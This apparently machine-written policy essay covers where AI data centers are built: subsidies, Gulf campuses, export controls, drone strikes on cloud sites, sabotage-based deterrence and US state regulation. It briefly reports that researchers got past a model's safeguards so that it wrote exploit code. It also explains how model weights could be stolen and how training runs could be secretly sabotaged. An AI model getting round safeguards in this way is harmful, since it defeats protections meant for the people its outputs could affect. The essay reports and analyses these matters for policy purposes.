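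Small differences in this ranking mean little because Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States. Their estimate for connecting to India's grid is based mainly on two projects. They also leave out early planning and permitting because these are hard to compare across countries. Their model therefore measures the wait for electricity better than the wait for permission to build, although they want governments to shorten both.

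### Why subsidies have to be large

Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the cost of building an AI data center, according to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, whose own model uses about 70 percent. This equipment costs roughly the same everywhere, and most countries import it.

Suppose a data center costs $100, of which $80 goes on equipment. A government that cuts the other costs by a quarter saves the company only $5. To save it $10, the government would have to halve those costs or pay for an eighth of the equipment.

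Compensating a company for choosing a slower country is even more expensive. Germany is 18 months slower than the United States. At the model's American prices, making up for that delay would cost $877 million for a 100-megawatt site, or almost $9 billion for a one-gigawatt site. The EU would give its largest gigafactories €1 billion each, and member states would match that sum.

Britain's electricity discount is modest by this measure. A saving of £80 million a year at a 500-megawatt site is equivalent to £16 million a year at a 100-megawatt site. Over twelve years, that would be worth about £134 million (roughly $180 million) today at the model's discount rate. A one-year delay costs an American site three times as much. Investors cannot count on twelve years of savings, because the government will review the discount in 2030. A grid connection five years earlier would be worth far more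 than the discount, if Britain can deliver it.

India's tax holiday is large enough to influence where a company builds. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it could save a 100-megawatt data center more than half a billion dollars, about as much as the center would gain by opening a year earlier. They still consider it a bad deal for the government, because faster approvals would probably cost less and because nobody knows how AI will change the economy over the next 20 years.

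A tax break also loses its effect when a rival copies it. Suppose two neighboring countries can each connect a data center in two years and would each collect $500 million in tax from it. If one waives the tax to win the project and the other does the same, the company again has no reason to prefer either country, and the one it picks collects nothing. If both agreed to keep the tax, the host would be $500 million better off, but each government would be tempted to break the agreement.

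Faster grid connections, by contrast, benefit a country's other industries even if its rivals build them too. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues admit that officials hurrying through shorter reviews might miss environmental risks.

Governments that can supply power quickly can demand something in return. Engadget's *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* reports that Dan Tomlinson, Britain's growth minister, says data centers will have to create jobs and invest in local communities to receive government support. In the model, 5 percent more revenue raises a data center's value by about 8.5 percent, well over twice the UAE's advantage over the United States. If demand for AI stays high, companies will want sites even where governments set demanding conditions.

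### Do countries also loosen their AI rules?

Burnard cites a UN scientific panel's warning that countries are competing to offer the most permissive AI rules. He adds that companies already look for the jurisdiction with the loosest rules, but he doesn't name any such company or any country that has attracted one this way.

The EU seems a good place to look for such competition. Its AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses welfare claims. Suppliers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, which became law in July 2026. Most now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from August 2028.

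Officials said the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready, and some member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. They also presented the delay as part of a broader effort to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive. Lobbying may also have contributed. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused but proposed the delay four months later.

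The EU's delay in applying AI Act rules gives companies little reason to build data centers there, because the Act covers systems used in the EU wherever the servers are. A bank in Frankfurt that scores loan applicants with AI has the same duties whether the software runs in Germany or Texas. The delay may still help companies that sell or use AI in Europe. The missing standards would also have caused problems without foreign competition. The delay is therefore weak evidence of a race to the bottom over data centers, and somewhat better evidence that worries about competitiveness weaken rules in general. A second delay after the standards are ready would be much stronger evidence.

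Copyright law could affect where companies build data centers, because it can restrict the training of AI models in a country. The British government had planned to let AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners objected, but dropped the plan after artists protested. OpenAI then paused its British project and said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to LBC's *OpenAI says energy costs and regulation hold back major UK investment*.

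Britain had therefore kept the stricter rule at the risk of losing an investment. But copyright may not have been OpenAI's main reason for pausing. Bill McCluggage, a former government IT official, told Computer Weekly that the company was probably also limiting its risks before selling shares to the public, and might be putting pressure on the government. Another government could give in to such pressure even if energy prices would have kept the company away anyway.

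### Hosting AI without delegating decisions to it

None of these offers transfers a government decision to an AI system. A data center in Scotland could run software that refuses loans in Brazil while British officials decide every permit themselves. A ministry can also let an AI agent running on servers abroad decide cases. India's tax holiday favors computing for foreign customers, so much of the capacity it attracts may have nothing to do with how India is governed.

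When OpenAI paused its data center in Britain, it said it would still carry out an agreement with the government to bring its most advanced AI into public services. The British government could therefore end up using OpenAI's models without an OpenAI data center in the country.

The EU's delay is more directly related to handing decisions to AI than any of the four offers, because it postpones the AI Act's human oversight requirements. Until December 2027, a company can sell applicant-ranking software in the EU without meeting those requirements. EU data protection law already restricts decisions by software alone that seriously affect a person, but it gives applicants less protection when a recruiter formally approves the ranking, even if the recruiter rarely changes it.

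## Data centers in the Gulf and the question of who may host them

The United States and the UAE top the Carnegie Endowment cost model's ranking of countries, but the ranking doesn't account for the war with Iran, whose drones can reach Abu Dhabi. A government whose companies build data centers abroad also has to consider what the host country itself might do with the machines.

### The campuses in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

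The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus, announced during President Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025. The original plan was to build up to 5 gigawatts of data centers on 26 square kilometers near Abu Dhabi. The company in charge is G42, which is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. The first part of the campus, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt data center that costs $30 billion. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and the first 200 megawatts should start running in 2026.

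Gulf Today (2025) cites an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce that a server with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 chips, and the whole campus about 2.5 million. The campus would raise the UAE's electricity consumption by a quarter, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). State-backed companies are building a solar and battery plant that should deliver 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027. They are also building a gas plant of the same size specifically for data centers.

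Saudi Arabia's state-controlled AI company, Humain, wants 3 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2030 but has financed much less. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* describes loans from November 2026 that pay for about 25 megawatts of chips, less than 1 percent of the goal. A month earlier, Humain had added 84 megawatts to its deal with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

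It is unclear how close Stargate UAE is to opening. The first 200 megawatts were almost finished in October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, and an executive at a state-owned AI company told the newspaper that work "never stopped". The National could not establish how far the work had progressed, and says everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned.

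### What a host government could do

*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, lists four dangers for the United States: theft, foreign law, dependence and physical attack. It opens a nine-month research project and does not yet estimate how likely each danger is. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google builds data centers abroad.

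A company can choose between countries before it builds a data center, but it cannot move the finished site, so the host government could then raise taxes or electricity prices. Oil and mining companies are familiar with this problem. AI companies are better protected because most of their money goes into chips that become outdated within a few years, and a government that overcharges them now may not get the next generation of chips.

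Data centers are also subject to the laws of the country that hosts them. That country's courts or security services could order a company to hand over customers' data or change how it operates. Brookings points out that even close allies have laws and intelligence services that do not always serve American interests.

In a serious dispute, the host country could cut the power or send in the police. Seizing the first stage of Stargate UAE would give it about 100,000 chips to train its own models or run services for another country. It could do this only once, because no American supplier would deliver again. A threat might therefore be more useful to the host than a seizure, and the more computing the United States has there, the stronger the threat. Brookings compares this with the world's dependence on chips from Taiwan, but doubts that AI data centers will ever be as concentrated as chip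 production is there.

The host, or a spy working at the data center, could also steal a model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* explains that weight files are terabytes in size, so nobody can memorize them and it is hard to send them out unnoticed. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer a 2-terabyte file in about four and a half hours. If the operator limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the transfer takes about half a year.

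Such a limit does not help against someone who can walk in and remove the drives. Many data centers rent space to several companies, and Lawfare warns that American and Chinese companies sometimes share a building, where an intruder could plant a spying device near a competitor's servers. Building abroad adds to the risk, but keeping the machines in the United States would not remove it. A 2025 report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found neither existing data centers nor AI companies secure enough to stop a foreign state from stealing weights.

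Brookings thinks the important question is which work should run in which country. Data centers that answer users' questions work better near those users, while a company can train a model almost anywhere. Brookings worries most about sites that develop new frontier models. Even a data center that only answers questions needs a copy of the model's weights, so keeping training at home protects research and unreleased models, but not the models that customers abroad already use.

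### What the supplier can do from abroad

Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model of AI as national power whose authors compare a country that buys AI equipment to one that buys fighter jets it cannot design or build. The jets stand on its own airfields, but the supplier can still cut off access. An American company and its government could put pressure on a host in several ways, some much faster than others:

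| Measure | Who can take it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new chips | US government | Slow: installed chips keep running but fall behind newer ones |
| Withhold spare parts and software updates | Suppliers, or a government that orders them to | Gradual: faults and security holes accumulate |
| Withdraw the staff who run the site | American operator | Quick, unless local engineers can replace them |
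| Suspend access to a model | Developer, or a government that orders it to | Within hours |

Suppose 5 percent of the chips in a seized data center fail each year and the host cannot replace them. After three years, about 86 percent would still work. Those would be enough to run existing models, but by then competitors would have faster chips. So a ban on new chips would not stop a host from using what it had seized, though it would make the seizure less valuable every year.

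Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with inventories and monitored shipments. They also suggest that chip makers update the software built into each chip so that the chip reports its location. These reports would show whether someone had moved chips from Abu Dhabi to China, but not whether a Chinese company was renting them over the internet.

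### From a worldwide rule to separate deals

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule on AI chip exports. It gave 18 close allies almost unrestricted access and continued to exclude China and other countries under arms embargoes. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027 and could qualify for more. Large American cloud companies could get separate approval to build abroad if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country in this middle group.

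The first stage of Stargate UAE would have exceeded the UAE's limit several times over, unless an approved American company had counted the chips against its own allowance. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department argued that it would stifle American innovation and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners.

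Trump made separate agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia while visiting the Gulf that same week. Reuters reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. TrendForce estimated that 500,000 chips would fill almost a gigawatt of data centers each year. In return, the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to a later Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

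The first approvals, in November 2025, were much smaller. The Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. That many chips would need about 68 megawatts, a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage, so to fill it G42 needed further approvals or partners that could import chips under their own licenses. Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* reports that a first batch of chips has arrived.

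Both sides of the American debate invoke China. The Cipher Brief reports that the White House presented the agreements as a way to expand American influence, while critics in both parties feared that the chips would reach China through the Gulf. Critics also worried that American companies would build in the Gulf instead of at home. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, took a middle position. It advised the government to continue with secure data centers in the Gulf, but with safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States in computing power.

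Competition with the same rival was an argument both for selling chips and for withholding them, so it cannot alone explain the choice. Money probably influenced it too. Nvidia had publicly attacked the January rule, which would have limited its sales. AI developers also need investors, and Brookings notes that the Gulf states have used their sovereign wealth to gain a position in AI infrastructure that countries with less capital cannot match.

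### Eighteen days without Anthropic's newest models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the company received an export control order to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

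Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says its own tests showed that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If so, the order kept foreigners from using a model whose reported abilities were available elsewhere.

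On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organizations, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for research.

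The order treated allies like rivals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls it unprecedented. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected it to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the actual arrangements as ad hoc.

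A country can therefore host a data center and still lose the model that runs in it. Suppose a ministry in Abu Dhabi had let Fable 5 decide permit applications on servers a few kilometers away. On June 12 it would have kept the building, the chips and the electricity but lost the model. It could have switched to an older version of Claude if it had already tested one for this work, or returned the work to its clerks if it still employed them. The more decisions a government has delegated to a foreign model, the more it has to lose from such an order. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the finished Stargate UAE could connect every government agency in the country to the most advanced models, which would make such orders matter much more.

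A government with its own copy of a model is harder to cut off. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Judge Lin found that the company could not access Claude once the department had installed it. Few foreign customers can expect the same arrangement for a frontier model, because handing over the weights makes them easier to steal. These customers can install models with published weights, but those tend to be less capable.

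### The drone attacks on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran began, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

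AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire at one site. On March 2 it confirmed the drone strikes in a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. The strikes had damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems had damaged more equipment.

Cloud companies divide each region into zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The attack took two of the UAE region's three zones offline. A customer with copies in two zones picked at random would have had a one-in-three chance of losing both. About 60 AWS services failed, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, and the outage affected banks and other financial institutions. Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes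 in the Middle East* reports that AWS urged customers to move critical work out of the region. AWS services there were still disrupted in September.

Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war. In October a former commander of the Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could be targets if fighting resumed.

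The UAE's government began to review its plans soon after the first attacks. In September, six people told Reuters about the changes under discussion. The UAE will probably build a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus. The network would have air defenses, electronic jammers, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. Some data centers may be underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, could go inside mountains. The first gigawatt will probably stay where it is, with added protection. G42 says the work is progressing as planned.

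Spreading out the data centers makes them harder to destroy but costs more, because every site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. Training a large model also works best when the chips are close together, so several smaller sites may be less effective than one large campus. The UAE attracted AI companies with speed and cheap power, and protecting their machines reduces both advantages.

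### Deterrence by sabotage

Iran attacked data centers as part of a war that had already begun. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states could also attack them to stop a rival from building superintelligence, and that fear of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a threatened state to attack a rival's project before it succeeds, but they add a second motive, the fear that the rival could lose control of it. AI projects are also relatively easy to sabotage. Each government should therefore expect to lose any project that frightens its rivals enough, and hold back.

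Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks by severity:

1. Spies collect information about the project.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Armed forces strike the data center or its power supply.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They expect the early steps to be enough. Their example of secret sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might not notice the tampering.

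To keep these threats from causing a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which actions would provoke which response. They would put large data centers far from cities and use inspections to tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI services. They would also have rivals agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. The UAE, however, plans to fortify its data centers. It has good reason to protect them from Iran, but building them under a mountain would also protect a project that China wanted to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this would work for the very largest computers, because building underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

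The March attacks support the claim that data centers are easy to damage, since a few drones disrupted a cloud region for more than six months. They are much weaker evidence for deterrence, because Iran hit commercial services that banks relied on rather than a project it was trying to stop, and its threats did not persuade G42 to abandon Stargate UAE.

Critics, including analysts at RAND, question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds, relying on what its spies have found. Suppose one AI project in 20 is dangerous, and spies report 90% of the dangerous projects but also 10% of the harmless ones. About two-thirds of the projects they report would then be harmless. Inspections could reduce these mistakes, but a rival that fears sabotage has reason to hide its work.

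Sabotage may also gain little time. If a developer keeps copies of its weights elsewhere, destroying a data center sets the project back by months, and the victim may return better protected and more hostile. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a temporary measure that allows time to reach agreements on inspection.

Hosting data centers abroad complicates deterrence. China might consider it less risky to attack an American company's data center in Abu Dhabi than one in Texas. That would make a Chinese threat to attack more believable, but the UAE would suffer the attack for a project that served the United States. A host aware of this could demand a promise of military protection, and Brookings warns that the United States might have to make more security commitments to defend data centers abroad.

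### Who accepts a foreign host

Few governments have to decide whether a rival should host their most important data centers, though probably none would want that. The United States chose the UAE, a partner, to host frontier data centers without considering China, and asked the UAE to cut AI ties with China first.

Most governments must realistically either use a foreign host or go without advanced computing. In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centers specialized for AI. At Stargate UAE's price, even 100 megawatts would cost about $3 billion, more than some low-income countries collect in taxes in a year. A government that cannot afford this can rent computing power abroad and pay only for what it uses, though it may dislike depending on a foreign company.

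The United States has reason to encourage foreign hosting. CNAS advised Washington to give other countries access to useful AI applications so that they would see less need for their own frontier computing power. A government that accepts the offer saves money, but the United States can still cut off its access. Some governments may therefore accept foreign hosting partly because a supplier has made it attractive, not only because they are poor.

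Access to chips, as well as money, can determine where AI computing is hosted. The UAE can afford its own data centers but cannot make the chips. Chinese companies also have money, but American export controls limit which chips they can buy. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had carried suitcases full of hard drives to Malaysia to train AI models on Nvidia chips there. They used a foreign host because they could not easily get that hardware at home.

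Fear of a rival can even be a reason to host abroad. Estonia, which borders Russia, keeps copies of its most important government databases in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that protects the site much like an embassy. If an invader destroyed the servers in Tallinn, the Estonian state could still prove who its citizens were and who owned each house. Estonia's copies hold records rather than AI models, and Luxembourg is an ally, but after the March attacks, an Emirati ministry that runs its services on AI agents would have a similar reason to keep a working copy of those systems in Europe.

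## American states, data centers and the argument from China

Critics of the Gulf agreements wanted American companies to build their data centers in the United States. But many Americans do not want to live near a data center, and state governments can tax, delay or ban them. States can also regulate AI itself. Federal officials cite rivalry with China as a reason to restrain the states. The states also compete with each other for data centers.

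### How Washington tried to override state AI laws

The Trump administration set out its strategy under the heading "Winning the Race" in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Lai (2025) reported in *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development* that the administration wanted looser regulation, faster permits and more energy for data centers. The administration also urged the federal government to withhold money from states with burdensome AI rules.

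Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the states have written their own. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, complains that some states impose contradictory duties, such as requiring websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they may collect to do so. CCIA estimates that a single national standard would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

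Senator Ted Cruz argued that the United States must put beating China ahead of regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). But Wu's *Techno-Federalism* (2025) finds that local governments in China play a central part in carrying out and experimenting with AI policy, and that both countries show signs of moving toward fragmented regulation. Having many sets of rules is therefore not a uniquely American handicap, although China's central government can overrule a city more easily than the US federal government can overrule a state.

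Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption, and it normally requires an act of Congress. Without one, the administration tried other means.

| Date | Attempt | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order that creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and bars states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money | No court ruling |
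| March 2026 | White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not law |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's draft statement that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal regulation | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill from a Republican and a Democrat | Under revision |

Colorado's experience suggests that such pressure might change state law even without a federal statute. In 2024 the state passed a law on AI systems that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC says the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).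 This is the closest the federal campaign has come to affecting the delegation of decisions to AI, because the old law covered software that influences decisions about people. But Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in 2025, before the task force existed, so they had doubts of their own. In Connecticut, the governor signed a broad AI law although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the ten-year moratorium. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft in June. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. States could not impose new duties on these developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents, but states could still regulate the companies and agencies that use AI.

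In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Later that month Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, published an outline that would make it a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, has not agreed to the change. Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, so a compromise or a stalemate is more likely than a victory for either side.

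Some Republicans also want states to keep their powers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and let states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online. He objected to the proposed override because "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

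### What Georgia pays for its data centers

Since 2018 Georgia has exempted qualifying data centers from state and local sales tax on computer equipment and some building materials. The state's own sales tax is 4 percent, so a company saves $40 million in state tax on every $1 billion of servers it buys, including replacements.

The University of Georgia evaluated the exemption for the state's Department of Audits and Accounts, whose *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) summarizes the results for the 2025 fiscal year. The researchers estimate that 70 percent of the data centers would exist without the exemption, so they credit it with only 30 percent of the industry's economic activity.

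| Result for fiscal year 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| State tax revenue given up | $474.2 million |
| Construction jobs due to the exemption | 8,505 |
| Jobs running data centers due to the exemption | 1,641 |
| Value added to the state economy | about $1.26 billion |
| New state tax revenue | $41.5 million |

Georgia's economy gained more than the treasury gave up, but most of that gain went to workers and companies as income. The treasury got back about nine cents for each dollar it gave up.

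Georgia's real loss is smaller than $474.2 million, because some of the data centers would not have come without the tax break, and the state could not have taxed those. If all the projects were of similar size, Georgia gave up about $332 million on the ones that would have come anyway. Subtracting the new revenue leaves a loss of about $290 million. In return, the state gained about 10,000 jobs, five out of six of them in construction.

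This result depends heavily on the 70 percent estimate, and nobody can observe what a company would have done without a tax break. That estimate differs greatly from the one used in DOAA's *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2022), which was made when the exemption was too new to have a record of use. The W.E. Upjohn Institute, which studies employment, estimated in 2018 that 75 to 98 percent of subsidized companies would have made the same choice without the subsidy, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). If the figure for Georgia is 90 percent, the loss rises to about $410 million and the number of jobs gained falls by two-thirds.

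The cost is growing, though forecasts differ on how fast. The university expects a loss of more than $700 million a year from 2027. Another state report put the loss for 2026 alone at $2.5 billion. Associated Press' *Democrats see Georgia’s failure to curb data centers as an electoral gift* (2026) puts the combined loss for state and local governments at nearly $3 billion in the year from July 2026.

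A county government can gain from a project that loses the state money. The auditors describe a typical complex near Atlanta, worth more than $2 billion, with an annual property tax bill of $33.6 million. Local officials waive $5.9 million of that and collect the rest. Local governments bear little of the state's sales tax loss, so they have good reason to welcome a data center even if it would have come to Georgia anyway.

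### What Georgia's lawmakers did

Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend the exemption for the largest projects. Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill, saying the change would be abrupt.

In 2026 legislators proposed moratoriums, protection for households' electricity bills and an early end to the exemption. Georgia Power, the main utility, plans to nearly double its fleet by adding about 13 gigawatts of generating capacity, mostly for data centers. Many residents fear they will pay for it, but the company says large users' payments could lower other customers' rates. The House passed a bill on utilities' contracts with data centers, but it failed in the Senate. When Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican senator, joined Democrats to demand stronger protection, Republican leaders abruptly ended the day's session.

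The legislature adjourned in April without changing anything. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers leave data center tax breaks intact, punt on energy costs* (2026) quotes Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, as saying the legislation would have "signaled that Georgia is closed for business". Her warning is about investors choosing another state, so it would apply equally if China had no AI industry.

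The exemption expires at the end of 2031, but data centers might then switch to another Georgia tax break, for technology companies that spend at least $15 million a year on computer equipment. The university concluded that they would switch if legislators extended this break beyond 2028 and let the exemption lapse. Tagami (2026), in *Computer equipment tax break yields little return for Georgia*, reports that the equipment break will cost $144.6 million in 2026 and produce less than $3 million in new tax revenue. Most of the companies would probably have bought the equipment anyway.

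### One state's gain and the nation's

The argument from China is about how much computing power the United States has, but a state tax break can mostly change only where in the country that computing power is located. Suppose a company will build one data center, in either Georgia or Alabama. If Georgia wins it by waiving its tax, the country has the same amount of computing power as if Alabama had won. The tax break strengthens the United States against China only if the company would otherwise have built later, built less or gone abroad.

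Other states have become less welcoming. New York has a moratorium on data centers, and Texas paused approvals for grid connections. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Arizona froze its sales tax exemption through 2029, as Priest (2026) reports in *Data centers dominated 2026 session*.

If New York turns a project away, the company can go to Georgia, and the country loses little except time, which is expensive according to the Carnegie Endowment's cost model. The loss grows as more states refuse, because fewer good sites remain. The best case for federal intervention is that states could together slow the whole country down, even though each may have a sensible local reason to refuse. But this case concerns moratoriums and power lines. It does not justify a bidding war over taxes, and it has no bearing on whether a state should be free to regulate software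 that screens job applicants.

### Who invokes China

Georgia Governor Brian Kemp has brought the national argument into local politics. In August 2026 he told business leaders in Gwinnett County that AI is "a race we cannot afford to lose" and that data centers would help with national defense. He called a proposed pause on new data centers "insane". But he also said that counties should be able to refuse data centers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia’s data center future* (2026). If he thought national security depended on them, he would probably not let every county refuse them. The Georgia Chamber of Commerce is recruiting local leaders who want data centers.

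Technology companies have used the argument for longer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced its history in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), and one of them covers much of the same material in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

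The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements in 2025 about the race with China. Its chief executive argues that a "patchwork" of state laws would let China surge ahead. The administration makes the same argument for overriding those laws. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan and cited the rivalry in every proposal, including those for faster data center construction, more use of AI in government and looser copyright rules for training data.

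Some people have shaped both the academic and official versions of the argument. Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang, who then ran the defense contractor Scale AI, published a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired a national commission that in 2021 recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

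Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors show who used the argument and what they wanted, but they do not establish how many votes it changed or that the speakers were insincere. Some of the speakers are true believers with legitimate concerns, according to the Transformer article. The magazine discloses that its main funder has supported two of the research organizations whose influence on chip export controls the article describes.

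Politicians of both parties talk about the race with China, but they draw different conclusions about regulation. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead in AI, and he also called for safeguards. At a Senate hearing that May, Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said they wanted to beat China. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the language of an arms race leads governments to sacrifice domestic rules. That fits the Trump administration better than Biden's, which accepted the race but still regulated AI companies.

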